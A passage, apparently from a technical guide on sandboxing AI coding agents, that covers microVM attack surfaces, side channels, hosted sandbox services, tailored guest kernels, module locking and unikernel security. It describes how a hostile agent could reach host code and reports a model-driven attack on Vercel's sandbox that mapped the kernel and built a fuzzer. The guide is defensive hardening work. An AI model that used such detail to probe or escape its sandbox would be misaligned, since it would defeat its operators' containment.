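4. The host gives the guest access to the container image. With most VMMs it uses virtio-fs, in which a helper process serves files from a host directory. Firecracker has no virtio-fs, so the host attaches the image as a virtual disk.
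5. The shim tells the guest agent to create the container. The guest agent mounts the image, sets up namespaces and cgroups inside the guest, and starts the process.
6. The shim carries output, signals and exit codes between containerd and the guest agent for as long as the container runs.

All containers in a pod share one guest kernel, so two tenants' agents should never share a pod.

Each part changes what a hostile agent can reach:

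| Part | Effect on the host's attack surface |
|---|---|
| Shim | Reads replies from the guest agent, which an attacker with root in the guest can forge, and often runs as root on the host |
| VMM | Emulates devices, with QEMU offering many more than Firecracker |
| Guest agent | Adds no host code of its own |
| virtio-fs helper | Opens and changes host files by name at the guest's request |
| Network setup | Joins the pod's virtual network card to a TAP device with host kernel rules |

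The virtio-fs helper weakens isolation the most, because the host kernel again follows paths that the agent's script chose. The helper restricts which directories the guest can see, but sharing the developer's home directory through it would expose the SSH key, just as mounting that directory in a container would.

Kata also needs machines with KVM. A guide from Coproduct, a small open-source project, suggests bare-metal instances on Amazon's Kubernetes service and certain machine types with nested virtualization on Google's. gVisor's default platform does not need KVM.

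### Cloud Hypervisor, libkrun and QEMU

Firecracker's omissions rule it out for some agents. The main alternatives offer more features and expose more host code:

| | Cloud Hypervisor | libkrun | QEMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Rust | Mostly Rust | C |
| Shares host directories | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPU access | Passes a whole GPU to the guest | Emulates a simple one | Both |
| Other features | Adding memory and processors while running, Windows guests | Runs on macOS as well as Linux | Displays, USB, sound, old PC hardware, other processor types |
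| Threads with a seccomp filter in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's test | 32 of 33 | 0 of 16 | Not tested |
| Distinct host calls in their Python test | 8 | 25 | Not tested |

**Cloud Hypervisor** is the closest to Firecracker. The threads that run the guest and emulate devices all have filters, and only the main thread has none. It has no jailer, so the builder has to supply the namespaces, user IDs and cgroup limits. Northflank argues that the choice between the two makes no meaningful difference to security in most cases. That seems fair if the builder adds the missing confinement and doesn't turn on extra devices. Passing a GPU to the guest, which is the usual reason to choose Cloud Hypervisor, brings in host kernel code that Firecracker never uses.

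The tested product that used Cloud Hypervisor also ran io_uring worker threads on the host. A builder who has disabled io_uring for the whole machine should check that disk access still works and is fast enough.

**libkrun** is a library that another program can include, which suits sandboxes on developers' own machines. microsandbox uses it to offer microVMs on macOS, Linux and Windows. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that microsandbox applied none of the seven hardening layers they looked for, such as seccomp filters, AppArmor profiles and dropped capabilities, although a user could add most of them from outside. An agent that takes over an unconfined VMM on a developer's laptop gets the developer's permissions, including access to their SSH key.

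**QEMU** supports almost all hardware, including devices from the 1990s. A builder can leave most devices out, and the "microvm" machine type does so by default, but ordinary desktop settings include far more of them. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, warns that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface for an agent skilled at hacking, and that even a harmless-looking feature such as a virtual display adds to it. This warning is about ready-made configurations and applies less to a VMM with five devices and a jailer.

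The test also included 28 checks for host details that code in the sandbox could read. These found none in the Firecracker and libkrun products, one under Cloud Hypervisor, two under gVisor and ten in the container. Cloud Hypervisor's leak was the processor's model name, which a configuration change would hide. Such details help an attacker identify the machine and choose an exploit, though they don't let anyone escape.

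One claim in the study is wrong or at least badly worded. Andronchik and Lokhmakov opened device files inside each microVM and concluded from the responses that a hostile guest could reach the host's drivers. A device file in a microVM normally leads to the guest kernel's driver, so the responses don't show that a guest can reach the host's.

### Side channels through shared hardware

A guest can sometimes learn another tenant's data without exploiting a software flaw. To save time, processors keep recently used data in caches and buffers, and run instructions early based on a prediction of what the program will do next. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in the hardware. Another program on the same processor may be able to infer secret data from those traces by timing its own operations. Spectre and Meltdown are the best-known attacks of this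 kind.

Simultaneous multithreading (SMT) makes the problem worse. It lets one processor core run two threads at once, so two tenants' guests may share the core's buffers at the same moment. *Production Host Setup Recommendations* lists these settings for hosts with several tenants:

| Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Turn SMT off | Stops two guests from using one core at the same moment |
| Turn on kernel page-table isolation | Hides most kernel memory from the processor while less privileged code runs |
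| Turn off same-page merging | Stops the host from combining identical memory pages, which can reveal what another guest holds |
| Turn on the Spectre and L1TF protections, with current processor firmware | Limits wrong guesses and clears the nearest cache before a guest runs |
| Use memory with Rowhammer protection | Makes it harder to change data by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory |
| Turn off swap, or encrypt it | Keeps guests' memory from remaining on the host's disk |

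Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023), in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, tested how well such settings worked. They ran existing test programs for these attacks on an Intel Skylake server, both directly on the host and between Firecracker guests. One leak appeared between guests but not between ordinary host processes. Turning SMT off didn't stop it. Clearing the processor's buffers when switching between programs did, but AWS's recommendations didn't include that protection. Some Spectre leaks between two guests taking turns on a core also continued with the recommended protections on and SMT off.

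Weissman and colleagues conclude that Firecracker itself adds negligible protection against these attacks and relies on the kernels and the processor's firmware for protection. AWS agreed with that description and planned to update its recommendations. It said additional measures protected its own services.

The tests used victim programs written to demonstrate the leaks, on an already old processor whose firmware the team had deliberately not updated. They show that the checklist was incomplete, but not how much data an attacker could steal from a current server. They also assumed a weaker attacker than an agent with root in its microVM, which may control the guest kernel.

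A checklist will go out of date again as researchers find new leaks. Linux reports its status for each known processor vulnerability in `/sys/devices/system/cpu/vulnerabilities/`, and a builder should review every file there after each kernel or firmware update.

Turning SMT off sacrifices the most performance, up to 30% of a processor's computing power according to Weissman and colleagues. Flatcar, a Linux distribution for container hosts, leaves SMT on by default because only certain workloads need it off. Its preferred fix for one Intel flaw is to turn off TSX, a little-used processor feature, which usually reduces performance less. A host where every sandbox belongs to one user can reasonably keep SMT on, since the sandboxes hold little data that must be kept from each other. A provider could also reserve whole cores or servers for each tenant, but that is wasteful for short-lived sandboxes.

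### Services that run agents in microVMs

**Vercel Sandbox** runs each sandbox in a Firecracker microVM on a physical server rented from AWS, and puts the customer's code in a container inside that microVM. Vercel (2026) treats only the microVM as the security boundary. It assumes that hostile code is already root in the container and controls the guest kernel. The container is for developers' convenience. A customer who runs code for several of its own users therefore shouldn't rely on containers within one sandbox to separate them.

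The sandbox's firewall runs on the host, where root in the guest can't change it. In August 2026, Vercel offered up to $1 million in total, and at most $50,000 per report, to researchers who could defeat either the microVM or the firewall. It didn't pay for container escapes that got no further than the guest kernel.

Before the challenge, Vercel's chief technology officer had an open-weight model without safeguards attack the sandbox. It didn't escape, but it mapped the guest kernel, built a virtual machine to test its ideas, and wrote a program to send the target many test inputs. One failed attempt is weak evidence that the boundary is sound, but it more strongly suggests that builders should expect agents to do this kind of research.

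**AWS Nitro Sandboxes**, launched in November 2026, offer a similar boundary to existing users of AWS's container services. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports that changing one field, `runtimeClassName`, puts a Kubernetes pod in its own Firecracker microVM at no extra charge. A confidential mode releases encryption keys only after the sandbox has proved which software it is running.

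AWS documents three limits:

- Sandboxes can't use GPUs.
- A machine can run at most five sandboxes per virtual processor. One with 64 virtual processors could therefore hold 320, well short of the "thousands" per server that Firecracker's website advertises.
- On machines with SMT, customers get half the compute. The likely reason is that AWS leaves one of each core's two threads unused, as the recommendations against side channels would require.

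The last limit can raise costs despite the "no extra charge", because a team whose agents spend their time compiling may need about twice as many virtual processors on SMT machines. The effect may be very small for agents that mostly wait for a model.

Other providers expose less of the underlying infrastructure. AWS's Lambda MicroVMs can keep an agent's memory and disk for up to eight hours and suspend the agent while it is idle. Microsoft made its microVM service generally available in October 2026. InfoQ's *Container Apps Express Reaches GA on a Newly Generally Available Sandbox Layer* (2026) attributes the subsecond start of applications built on that service to a pool of machines prepared in advance.

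**Kubernetes Agent Sandbox** manages sandboxes on a cluster but doesn't isolate them itself. It adds a `Sandbox` resource for a single, long-lived environment with a stable identity. As Podala Narasimha describes, optional extensions supply templates, claims (requests for a sandbox made from a template) and pools of sandboxes that have already started. A short definition might look like this:

```yaml
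apiVersion: agents.x-k8s.io/v1alpha1
kind: Sandbox
metadata:
  name: fix-failing-test
spec:
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      runtimeClassName: kata-vm-isolation
      automountServiceAccountToken: false
      containers:
        - name: workspace
          image: registry.example/agent-tools:stable
          resources:
            limits:
              cpu: "2"
              memory: 4Gi
```

The `runtimeClassName` line determines how strong the boundary is. Microsoft's Kubernetes service uses the name `kata-vm-isolation` for Kata, and other clusters use other names. AWS Labs publishes a gVisor setup for Amazon's Kubernetes service. If the line is missing and no other rule in the cluster selects a runtime, the agent gets an ordinary container on the host's kernel, even though the resource is still called a sandbox.

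Setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` keeps the pod from automatically receiving the token that would let its code call the cluster's API. The resource limits protect other pods from a runaway test.

Keeping a pool of ready sandboxes saves users from waiting for a microVM to boot, but a used sandbox should return to the pool only after the system has rebuilt it from scratch. Podala Narasimha recommends a fresh sandbox for each session, because one that is kept after a user leaves can pass files or malicious instructions to the next user.

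## Building a small guest kernel and locking its modules

Every microVM needs a guest kernel, and the builder can leave most of Linux out of it. But an agent with root in an ordinary Linux guest can load a kernel module, and a module can do anything the kernel can. The agent can then control the guest kernel without exploiting a bug, however small the kernel is. A small guest kernel therefore protects little unless the builder also stops root from adding code to it or runs the agent's commands with fewer privileges.

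### What a smaller guest kernel protects

If the agent's commands run as an ordinary user, or in a container inside the guest, they normally have to exploit a kernel bug to take over the guest. Leaving code out of the kernel removes some such bugs.

This matters most when the operator runs its own programs in the guest. In *The box an agent runs in*, Adwankar inspects the Firecracker guest that runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for people who use it from a phone. The kernel version was `6.18.5-fc-v20`, which Adwankar takes to be a custom Firecracker build. The guest's first process, which belonged to the operator, mounted the disks and took instructions from the host over vsock. The user's shell couldn't read this process's memory, even with the capability that normally permits debugging other processes. The guest kernel enforces that restriction, so code that takes over the kernel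 can ignore it. These are one outsider's observations, and they don't show which features the kernel leaves out.

A smaller kernel also starts faster and uses less memory, though the time saved may be hard to notice. Adwankar measured about 430 milliseconds until the first process started and 6.4 seconds until the harness started, so a kernel that booted instantly would have shortened the wait by less than 7%.

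A small guest kernel does much less to protect the host. The VMM provides the virtual devices, so removing a driver from the guest leaves the device in place. Code that controls the guest kernel can write directly to the device's registers and queues without Linux's drivers. The guest's configuration also has no effect on the host's own networking code. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* reported a flaw in that code that a guest's packets could trigger. The fix had to go into the host's kernel.

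The guest kernel can still add a step to an attack on the host. For example, using Firecracker's PCI flaw to run code on the host might have required a custom guest kernel, which an agent confined to an ordinary user account can't easily install. This extra step helps, but a builder should still choose the VMM and patch the host as if the agent already controlled the guest kernel.

### How much code tailoring removes

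Distributions turn on nearly every kernel option because they don't know what their users will run. Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues (2013), in *Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring*, measured how much of such a kernel a server could do without. Linux had more than 11,000 options at the time, so they wrote a tool to choose among them:

1. The tool records which kernel code runs while a distribution's kernel handles the server's normal work.
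2. It matches that code to lines in the source and works out which options include those lines.
3. It adds any options that these depend on, turns off the rest and produces a configuration ready to compile.

The tool doesn't change the kernel's source code, so it can't introduce new bugs there.

To measure the result, the team mapped which kernel functions call which others. *Entry functions* are the ones an attacker can call directly, such as system calls. *Barrier functions* stop the attacker from going further, for example by checking for a capability. After removing the barriers from the map, the team counted every function that an attacker could still reach from an entry function. The simplest score adds up a value for each of these functions:

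attack surface = sum of μ(f) over every reachable function f

Here μ(f) can be the number of lines in the function, a measure of how many branches it has, or 1 if it had a published vulnerability in the previous seven years and 0 otherwise.

Kurmus and colleagues calculated attack surface scores for two kinds of attacker, one that could reach the entire running kernel and every module it might load, and an unprivileged process trying to break out of a sandbox. Tailoring reduced the attack surface by about 50% to 85% for a web server and a workstation that shared files over a network, and caused no slowdown or instability.

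That range is too optimistic for an agent's guest. The tests started from a distribution's kernel, while a microVM configuration has already dropped most drivers, so there is less left to remove. Each test machine also had a fixed job, unlike an agent's guest. An agent with root passes the capability checks that would stop an unprivileged process, so the attack surface it can reach is closer to the whole kernel.

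*MultiK* (2019), which presents a way to run several specialised kernels on one machine, describes other limits of this method. Lists of options to keep or remove go out of date as the kernel and applications change. The tool needs a complete profile of what the applications use. A kernel that serves many applications has to include every feature any of them needs, so less code can be removed.

### Lupine Linux

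In *A Linux in Unikernel Clothing*, Kuo, Williams and colleagues (2020) describe Lupine Linux, a cut-down Linux meant to match the size and speed of unikernels, which each combine one application with only the operating system code it needs. They found that using the same kernel for different applications could add surprisingly little to it.

Linux 4.0 had 15,953 options. Firecracker's guest configuration turned on about 830 of them, so choosing a microVM configuration had already removed the great majority. The team then removed about 550 more by hand, leaving 283. They sorted the removed options into two groups:

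- *About 311 depended on the application.* They included roughly 100 for networking, 55 for cryptography, 35 for file systems, 20 for compression and up to 65 for debugging.
- *The rest served no purpose in a unikernel.* They supported several processes, or hardware that a virtual machine in the cloud doesn't have.

Some kernel options control individual system calls. Redis, for instance, needed the options for `epoll` and `futex`, and the web server nginx also needed those for asynchronous I/O and for event notifications.

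The team then tested the 20 most popular applications on Docker Hub, which accounted for 83% of its downloads. All 20 ran once it had restored 19 kernel options. One kernel with about 302 options could therefore run them all, which makes a separate kernel for each application hard to justify. A coding agent needs more options because it also runs compilers, test suites and perhaps a container daemon.

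Lupine's kernel image was 4 MB. It booted in 23 milliseconds and used 21 MB of memory, and applications handled up to 33% more requests than with Firecracker's standard guest kernel. These figures come from an old kernel and small server programs, so an agent's guest will probably need a larger image, more memory and more time to boot.

Lupine also used a patch that speeds up system calls by running the application in ring 0 with the kernel. An agent's host should leave this patch out, because it would give the agent's code control of the guest kernel from the start. Leaving it out loses little speed, since the patch cut the time of some system calls by up to 40% but improved the performance of whole applications by only 4%. Most of Lupine's gains came from removing kernel options.

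An agent's guest also needs to support multiple processes and usually multiple processors. Kuo and colleagues found that separate address spaces for processes added almost no overhead and that multiprocessor support slowed programs by at most 8%.

### Building the kernel

A builder should start from the guest configuration published for the chosen VMM, on a kernel series that will receive security fixes for several years. Starting from a distribution's configuration means finding and removing thousands of options. For a coding agent, a reasonable first attempt looks like this:

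| Part of the kernel | Keep | Remove |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Virtio disk, network card, vsock and random-number source | USB, graphics, sound, wireless and physical disk controllers |
| File systems | ext4, overlayfs, temporary files in memory, `/proc` and `/sys` | Network file systems and disk formats from other operating systems |
| Sockets and protocols | IPv4, IPv6, Unix sockets and vsock | AF_ALG, RDS, SCTP and multipath TCP |
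| Debugging | `ptrace` and file watching | Direct access to kernel memory, kernel probes and `kexec`, which starts another kernel from the running one |

Rarely used protocols are good candidates for removal. Kurmus and colleagues cite RDS, a socket type with a bug that let attackers read and write kernel memory. More recently, The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reports that Anthropic exploited a flaw in Linux's TCP code to run commands as root on servers that used multipath TCP, which lets one connection use several network paths. Dropping multipath TCP would remove the feature those servers shared, but may not remove the underlying bug.

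The builder can put the changes in a short file and merge it with the VMM's configuration:

```text
CONFIG_EXPERT=y
CONFIG_VIRTIO_BLK=y
CONFIG_VIRTIO_NET=y
CONFIG_VSOCKETS=y
CONFIG_VIRTIO_VSOCKETS=y
CONFIG_EXT4_FS=y
CONFIG_OVERLAY_FS=y
# CONFIG_MODULES is not set
# CONFIG_IO_URING is not set
# CONFIG_MPTCP is not set
# CONFIG_CRYPTO_USER_API_HASH is not set
# CONFIG_CRYPTO_USER_API_SKCIPHER is not set
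# CONFIG_CRYPTO_USER_API_RNG is not set
# CONFIG_CRYPTO_USER_API_AEAD is not set
# CONFIG_KEXEC is not set
# CONFIG_KEXEC_FILE is not set
# CONFIG_DEVMEM is not set
# CONFIG_PROC_KCORE is not set
```

Setting an option to `y` compiles that feature into the kernel. `CONFIG_EXPERT` makes it possible to turn off some options that Linux otherwise keeps on, including the one for io_uring. The four `CRYPTO_USER_API` options together control AF_ALG. The last four lines remove `kexec` and two files through which root can read or change memory.

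A builder has to remove unneeded features before turning off `CONFIG_MODULES`, because Linux's configuration system then converts any feature still marked as a module into built-in code. Turning off modules in a distribution's configuration without removing those features first produces a very large kernel.

The configuration system can also override the builder's settings. One option can force another on, or disappear because something it depends on is missing. The kernel's `merge_config.sh` script warns about requested values that didn't make it into the final configuration file, which the builder should read before compiling.

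The builder next tests the traced workload, including any special tools. A container daemon, for example, usually needs eBPF on current systems to control access to devices. When a test fails, the builder should restore the missing option instead of its whole category. A few tests should also confirm that removed features are gone, for instance by trying to create an AF_ALG socket.

A speaker at the open-source conference FOSDEM (2025) proposed automating kernel configuration by examining a container image and adding options to a bare minimum, instead of removing options from a larger configuration. This suits an image with one fixed application better than one in which an agent installs new software.

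Most of the work is in maintaining the kernel. When the TCP report appeared, Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux still had no fix. An operator that builds its own kernel can take a fix from the Linux project without waiting for a distribution, but somebody has to notice the fix, rebuild the kernel, repeat the tests and replace any snapshots that contain the old kernel. The `make listnewconfig` command lists options that a new kernel version has introduced, so the operator can review them instead of accepting the defaults. A small team that can't apply fixes promptly is safer with a larger kernel that somebody else keeps patched.

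### Replit's rebuilt engine

Replit, whose customers build software with agents, shows how much a general-purpose guest has to keep. Its older engine ran customers' code in Docker containers on rented virtual machines. *Inside Replit’s New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Chávez, Dellaluce and Abdulhussein, 2026) explains how the company replaced it. Replit began the replacement in November 2025, used the new engine internally by February 2026 and then moved hundreds of millions of projects to it.

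Each sandbox now has its own microVM. A supervisor on the host starts the microVM, sets up its network and launches containers inside it. A minimal init process in the guest starts, stops and monitors those containers, and communicates with the host over vsock. The containers isolate processes within a sandbox, and KVM isolates sandboxes from each other and from the host.

In this design, a small guest kernel helps protect the process that manages the containers. If the agent's code runs in a container with limited privileges, it has to compromise the guest kernel before it can control that process. Replit uses the smaller kernel alongside reduced privileges, network isolation and protection of credentials.

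But the product's features limit what the kernel can leave out:

| What the engine offers | What the guest kernel needs |
|---|---|
| Containers inside the sandbox | Namespaces, cgroups and usually overlayfs |
| Shared host directories | The virtio-fs driver and the file system code behind it |
| Disks attached while the guest runs | Support for adding devices |
| Environments that start their own virtual machines | KVM inside the guest |

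Replit chose Cloud Hypervisor partly because it supports adding devices and sharing directories. Replit keeps a pool of running microVMs and attaches a customer's disk to one when needed, so the customer doesn't wait for a boot. With such a pool, boot time is a weak reason to shrink the kernel. Shared directories and nested virtual machines enlarge the host's attack surface, and removing options from the guest kernel can't offset that increase.

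In October 2026, Chávez wrote in *Replit’s Architecture Behind Secure Agent Work* that Replit's existing isolation had prevented exploitation of newly disclosed kernel vulnerabilities. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't identify which protection worked. The attacks might have failed because of the microVM boundary, a missing kernel feature or restrictions on the containers, so the account is weak evidence for small kernels in particular.

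### Controls on modules

Moving a feature into a module doesn't remove it from the attack surface if a program can make the kernel load that module. Kurmus and colleagues therefore counted such modules as part of the attack surface even when they weren't loaded. Linux has several controls over module loading.

**Building without module support** is the strongest option. With `CONFIG_MODULES` off, not even root can load a module. Software that ships its own driver won't work, and adding a feature means building a new kernel and restarting the guest. This is a small inconvenience in a microVM, because its virtual hardware is known in advance and most guests don't run for long. Guests that run agents' code should be built this way by default.

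If a kernel needs modules while it starts, the operator can lock them afterward by setting `kernel.modules_disabled` to 1. This stops all module loading and unloading until the next boot, and root can't reverse it. Modules already loaded keep working. Anything that needs another module later fails, sometimes in a confusing way. For example, a firewall command may reject a valid rule because the module for that type of rule isn't loaded. A guest restored from a snapshot keeps the setting if it was on when the operator took the snapshot.

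**Signature checks** make the kernel verify who built a module. A kernel with ordinary signature support may still load an unsigned module and only record the event. To refuse unsigned modules, the builder must enable `CONFIG_MODULE_SIG_FORCE` or start the kernel with `module.sig_enforce=1`. This blocks an attacker's own module, but it also blocks third-party drivers, such as some GPU drivers, until the operator signs them. The private signing key must stay off the machine. Signatures don't shrink the attack surface much, because a distribution also signs its modules for obscure protocols and devices, including those with bugs.

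**Limits on automatic loading** deal with those signed but unneeded modules. When a program asks for an unfamiliar socket type, the kernel can run a helper, normally `modprobe`, to find and load the right module, and the program may need no special privileges. Setting `kernel.modprobe` to an empty string stops these requests but still lets an administrator load modules by hand. Administrators can instead block selected modules in `modprobe`'s configuration. A `blacklist` line there stops a module from loading through its aliases, which automatic requests normally use, but not by its own name. An `install` line that runs `/bin/false` blocks both. Root can undo all of these settings, so they mainly restrict ordinary processes and containers.

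**Kernel lockdown** closes other routes by which root could change the kernel. It has two modes:

| Mode | What it blocks | What it may break |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Changing the running kernel, through unsigned modules, direct access to memory and device registers, or an unsigned kernel started with `kexec` | Third-party drivers, hibernation, some hardware tools and fast restarts |
| Confidentiality | Everything above, plus reading secrets from kernel memory | Kernel tracing, some profilers and many eBPF monitors |

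An administrator can select a mode when the kernel starts, with `lockdown=integrity` or `lockdown=confidentiality`, or raise it later. Nobody can lower it without restarting.

In the guest, integrity mode suits most coding agents. It stops root from writing directly to the virtual devices' registers, so an agent with root usually needs a guest kernel bug to send malformed requests to a device. Root can still choose the contents of the packets it sends. Confidentiality mode makes sense if the operator keeps secrets in the guest's kernel and the agent doesn't need kernel tracing, but keeping those secrets on the host is safer.

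With lockdown enabled, root has to find a bug to compromise the kernel, and removing code leaves fewer bugs to find. The combination is still weaker than the microVM boundary, because root can reach a lot of kernel code that ordinary users can't.

### Why the host needs these controls more

A module loaded in a guest can damage only that guest unless it escapes through the VMM or KVM, while a module loaded on the host runs in ring 0, in the kernel that every tenant's guest runs on.

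The risk is greatest on a host that runs agents in ordinary containers. A container normally lacks the capability to load modules, but a process inside it can request an unusual socket type, and the host kernel may then load a module from the host's disk. This makes code reachable that nobody on the machine uses. On hosts where AF_ALG was a module, blocking that module from loading would have protected every container from the 2026 flaw, even those without a seccomp profile, if it wasn't already loaded. gVisor and Firecracker reduce this problem because they don't pass the agent's socket requests to the host kernel.

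On a server dedicated to microVMs, the operator can load everything at startup and then close the door. These commands are for an Intel machine that uses vsock through the host kernel:

```sh
modprobe -a kvm_intel tun vhost_vsock
# Apply the firewall rules and run a test sandbox here.
sysctl -w kernel.kexec_load_disabled=1
sysctl -w kernel.modules_disabled=1
```

The test sandbox makes the kernel load any other modules the operator forgot. The second command stops root from using `kexec` to start a new kernel in which modules work again. Like the module setting, it can't be switched back once set.

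This arrangement prevents live patching, because Linux delivers live patches as modules. An operator that can move sandboxes elsewhere and restart servers quickly can accept that. One that depends on live patches should keep module loading enabled but require signatures, turn off automatic loading and use integrity mode. Delaying a fix for a known host bug would usually be riskier than allowing modules to load.

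These controls help less once an attacker has root on the host, because root can read tenants' disk images and control their VMMs without loading a module. Requiring signatures and using lockdown still make it harder for the attacker to hide in the kernel or survive a restart, especially if the machine's firmware also checks the kernel's signature at boot. That makes the attack easier to investigate, though the attacker may already have taken the tenants' data.

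## Replacing the guest operating system with a unikernel

A unikernel is a single application linked with only the operating system code it needs and run as a virtual machine. Most unikernels drop the separation between kernel and programs that a cut-down Linux guest keeps. KVM and the VMM still separate the guest from the host, so the main changes are inside the guest. It becomes smaller and starts faster, but it can't do much of what a coding agent needs.

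### From source code to running guest

iximiuz Labs' *Hands-On Introduction to Unikernels* builds the web server nginx with Unikraft, an open-source unikernel project:

1. The builder chooses the VMM that will run the image and the operating system parts that nginx needs. These include networking and a simple file system, but no disk driver.
2. The builder packs nginx's configuration and web pages into an archive that will become part of the image.
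3. The build tools compile nginx, a C library, a networking library and Unikraft's own code, and link them into one executable file. This takes about two minutes.
4. The VMM loads that file as it would load a guest kernel. Start-up code unpacks the archive into memory and then starts nginx.

In a unikernel, nginx opens its configuration file by calling a function in the same program. Nginx already runs in the guest's ring 0, so the processor doesn't have to switch from ring 3, which saves time on every call. But nginx and the file system code also share one address space, so the processor doesn't stop a faulty nginx from overwriting the file system's data.

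The finished image was about 2 MB, while nginx, the C library and the Linux kernel on the same machine totaled almost 60 MB. That comparison overstates the unikernel's size advantage, because 56 MB of the total was a distribution's general-purpose kernel. Lupine Linux, the cut-down kernel from 2020, was only 4 MB.

Start-up times also need careful comparison. *Unikraft* (2021) reported total boot times of 3 to 40 milliseconds, and found that nginx, SQLite and Redis performed 1.7 to 2.7 times as well as in Linux guests. OSv, another unikernel, can boot in about 5 milliseconds on Firecracker with 11 MB of memory, a read-only file system and networking off, according to Ecosyste.ms' *OSv*, which reproduces the project's own description. With its default file system, OSv takes about 40 milliseconds on Firecracker and 200 on ordinary QEMU. Lupine, a small Linux kernel, booted in 23 milliseconds,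 which is competitive with many of these results. The difference matters mainly to services that start a new guest for every calculation.

### Why coding agents strain the design

A shell traditionally starts a command by calling `fork`, which copies the shell's process. The copy then calls `exec` to replace itself with the new program. The copy needs its own address space so that the same addresses can refer to different memory in each process. A unikernel has only one address space, so it can't implement `fork` this way.

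Much of the software an agent might install depends on `fork`. In *μFork*, Kressel, Lefeuvre and Olivier (2025) found it in half of the 50 most popular Debian packages and 46% of the 50 most popular C projects on GitHub. Redis uses it to save its data while still answering requests, and OpenSSH uses it to isolate less trusted parts of the program.

Package installation is also difficult in a unikernel, because `npm install` can start other processes, such as a shell that runs a script that starts a compiler. Debugging is difficult because a debugger normally runs as a second process that controls the first. Remote access is difficult because there is usually no shell to log in to. *uIO* (2024) describes unikernels as mainly research prototypes for these reasons, and argues that adding ordinary processes and a shell would sacrifice their benefits.

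Developers have tried several ways around the missing `fork`:

- *Load the new program into a free part of the same address space.* This works when a program calls `exec` straight after `fork`. Kressel and colleagues list OSv as supporting this pattern, but without isolation between the programs.
- *Copy the whole virtual machine.* Nephele does this, but the hypervisor has to support it, and each copy takes far longer than an ordinary `fork`.
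- *Copy the process to new addresses and correct its pointers.* Kressel and colleagues built this into a version of Unikraft. It took 54 microseconds, 3.7 times faster than `fork` on FreeBSD and 198 times faster than Nephele. It depends on CHERI, a processor extension that marks pointers and limits the memory each one can reach. The prototype runs on an Arm development board, so it's no help on an ordinary server.

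A builder could also start a separate unikernel for each command. But commands that normally exchange data through pipes and local sockets would then need a network or a channel supplied by the VMM, and existing build scripts aren't written for that.

### What Unikraft, OSv and Nanos can run

All three projects can run programs compiled for Linux, so a builder doesn't always have to link the application from source.

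**Unikraft** supports both approaches. Unikraft's *Compatibility* says the 160 or more system calls that Unikraft implements are enough for Redis, SQLite, Python, Ruby and Go. A missing call returns a "not implemented" error, which many programs tolerate. Unmodified programs must be position-independent, meaning they can load at any address. Most Linux distributions build programs this way, but Go programs often aren't position-independent (Unikraft, 2024), so some tools an agent downloads won't start.

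Unikraft's support for Linux programs is still growing. Unikraft (2025) added signals, which Linux programs use to interrupt or stop one another, and called them a critical step towards supporting several processes. Unikraft (2026) added the `brk` memory call and a virtio-fs driver. The driver lets a guest use host directories, which weakens isolation just as it does in Kata Containers. But Unikraft's *FAQ* still says that its kernel runs a single process at a time and can't load 32-bit programs.

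**OSv** loads unmodified Linux programs and their libraries. It can run Java, Python, Node.js, Ruby, Go and Rust applications. QEMU's *Using virtio-fs on a unikernel* (2020) says that OSv leaves out `fork` by design. OSv also lacks most files under `/proc`, which tools such as `ps` read, and doesn't let a signal interrupt a waiting system call as Linux does. A small group of volunteers maintains OSv, which matters if a host needs security fixes quickly.

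**Nanos** runs one program in one process. Unlike the other two, it keeps the processor's boundary between the kernel and the application, giving up some speed for security. It has no user accounts or remote login, and relies on the hypervisor to separate different programs and users. An agent can run an unmodified Linux program in the guest, but can't start a second program there.

The company Unikraft sells a cloud service for agents and other workloads. It describes the service as running "minimal, Linux-based" microVMs and says the service is not the open-source unikernel project. In its *FAQ*, the company recommends getting an application to work on TinyX, its slimmed-down Linux kernel, before trying the Unikraft kernel for extra speed. Unikraft knows unikernels well, but it has evidently found that many customers need Linux.

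Unikraft's *Release 13* (2026) added a ready-made sandbox for untrusted code. It also let operators replace the guest kernel without rebuilding each customer's image. Replacing the kernel is harder with a fully linked unikernel, because a fix to its networking code means relinking and redeploying every application that includes that code.

### Does less code make the guest safer?

Supporters argue that a unikernel contains little code to attack and no shell for an intruder to use, and that the hypervisor isolates it from everything else. In 2019, two researchers at the security company NCC Group tested how well the unikernel itself resists attack.

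Michaels and Dileo (2019), in *Assessing Unikernel Security*, examined Rumprun, which reuses code from the NetBSD operating system, and IncludeOS. They wrote small test programs and read the source code to look for protections that ordinary operating systems provide. Three of them were:

- *Address space layout randomization (ASLR)*, which puts code and data at unpredictable addresses.
- *W^X*, a rule that no area of memory can be both writable and executable.
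- *Stack canaries*, secret values that reveal when a program has written past the end of a buffer.

Neither IncludeOS nor Rumprun had ASLR. All of IncludeOS's memory was both writable and executable, and so were Rumprun's stack, heap and data. The canaries in both were always zero or absent. Rumprun's standard configurations also included many unneeded libraries, which weakens the claim that unikernels contain only what the application uses.

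Michaels and Dileo accepted that unikernels have a much smaller attack surface and that attackers would find it harder to get in. Their objection was that an attacker who does get in immediately controls the kernel too. NanoVMs' *Assessing Unikernel Security*, a reply from the company behind Nanos, points out that unikernels differ widely in their aims and in how actively people maintain them. Later tests support that point. In 2022, X41 D-Sec's *Missing or weak mitigations in various unikernels* reported on several newer projects:

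| Unikernel and year of report | ASLR | W^X | Stack canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumprun, 2019 | No | Partly | Not working |
| IncludeOS, 2019 | No | No | Not working |
| OSv, 2022 | No | No | Not working |
| Unikraft, 2022 | No | Partly | Available, with a weak default |
| Nanos, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In 50 starts of Nanos, the supposedly random canary took only four different values. The developers fixed this within two hours of the report.

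Rumprun had been largely unmaintained since late 2016, so Michaels and Dileo wrote patches themselves. The patches fixed most of the problems but did not add ASLR, which would have required a new memory system. IncludeOS's developers planned to release their fixes in version 0.14.1.

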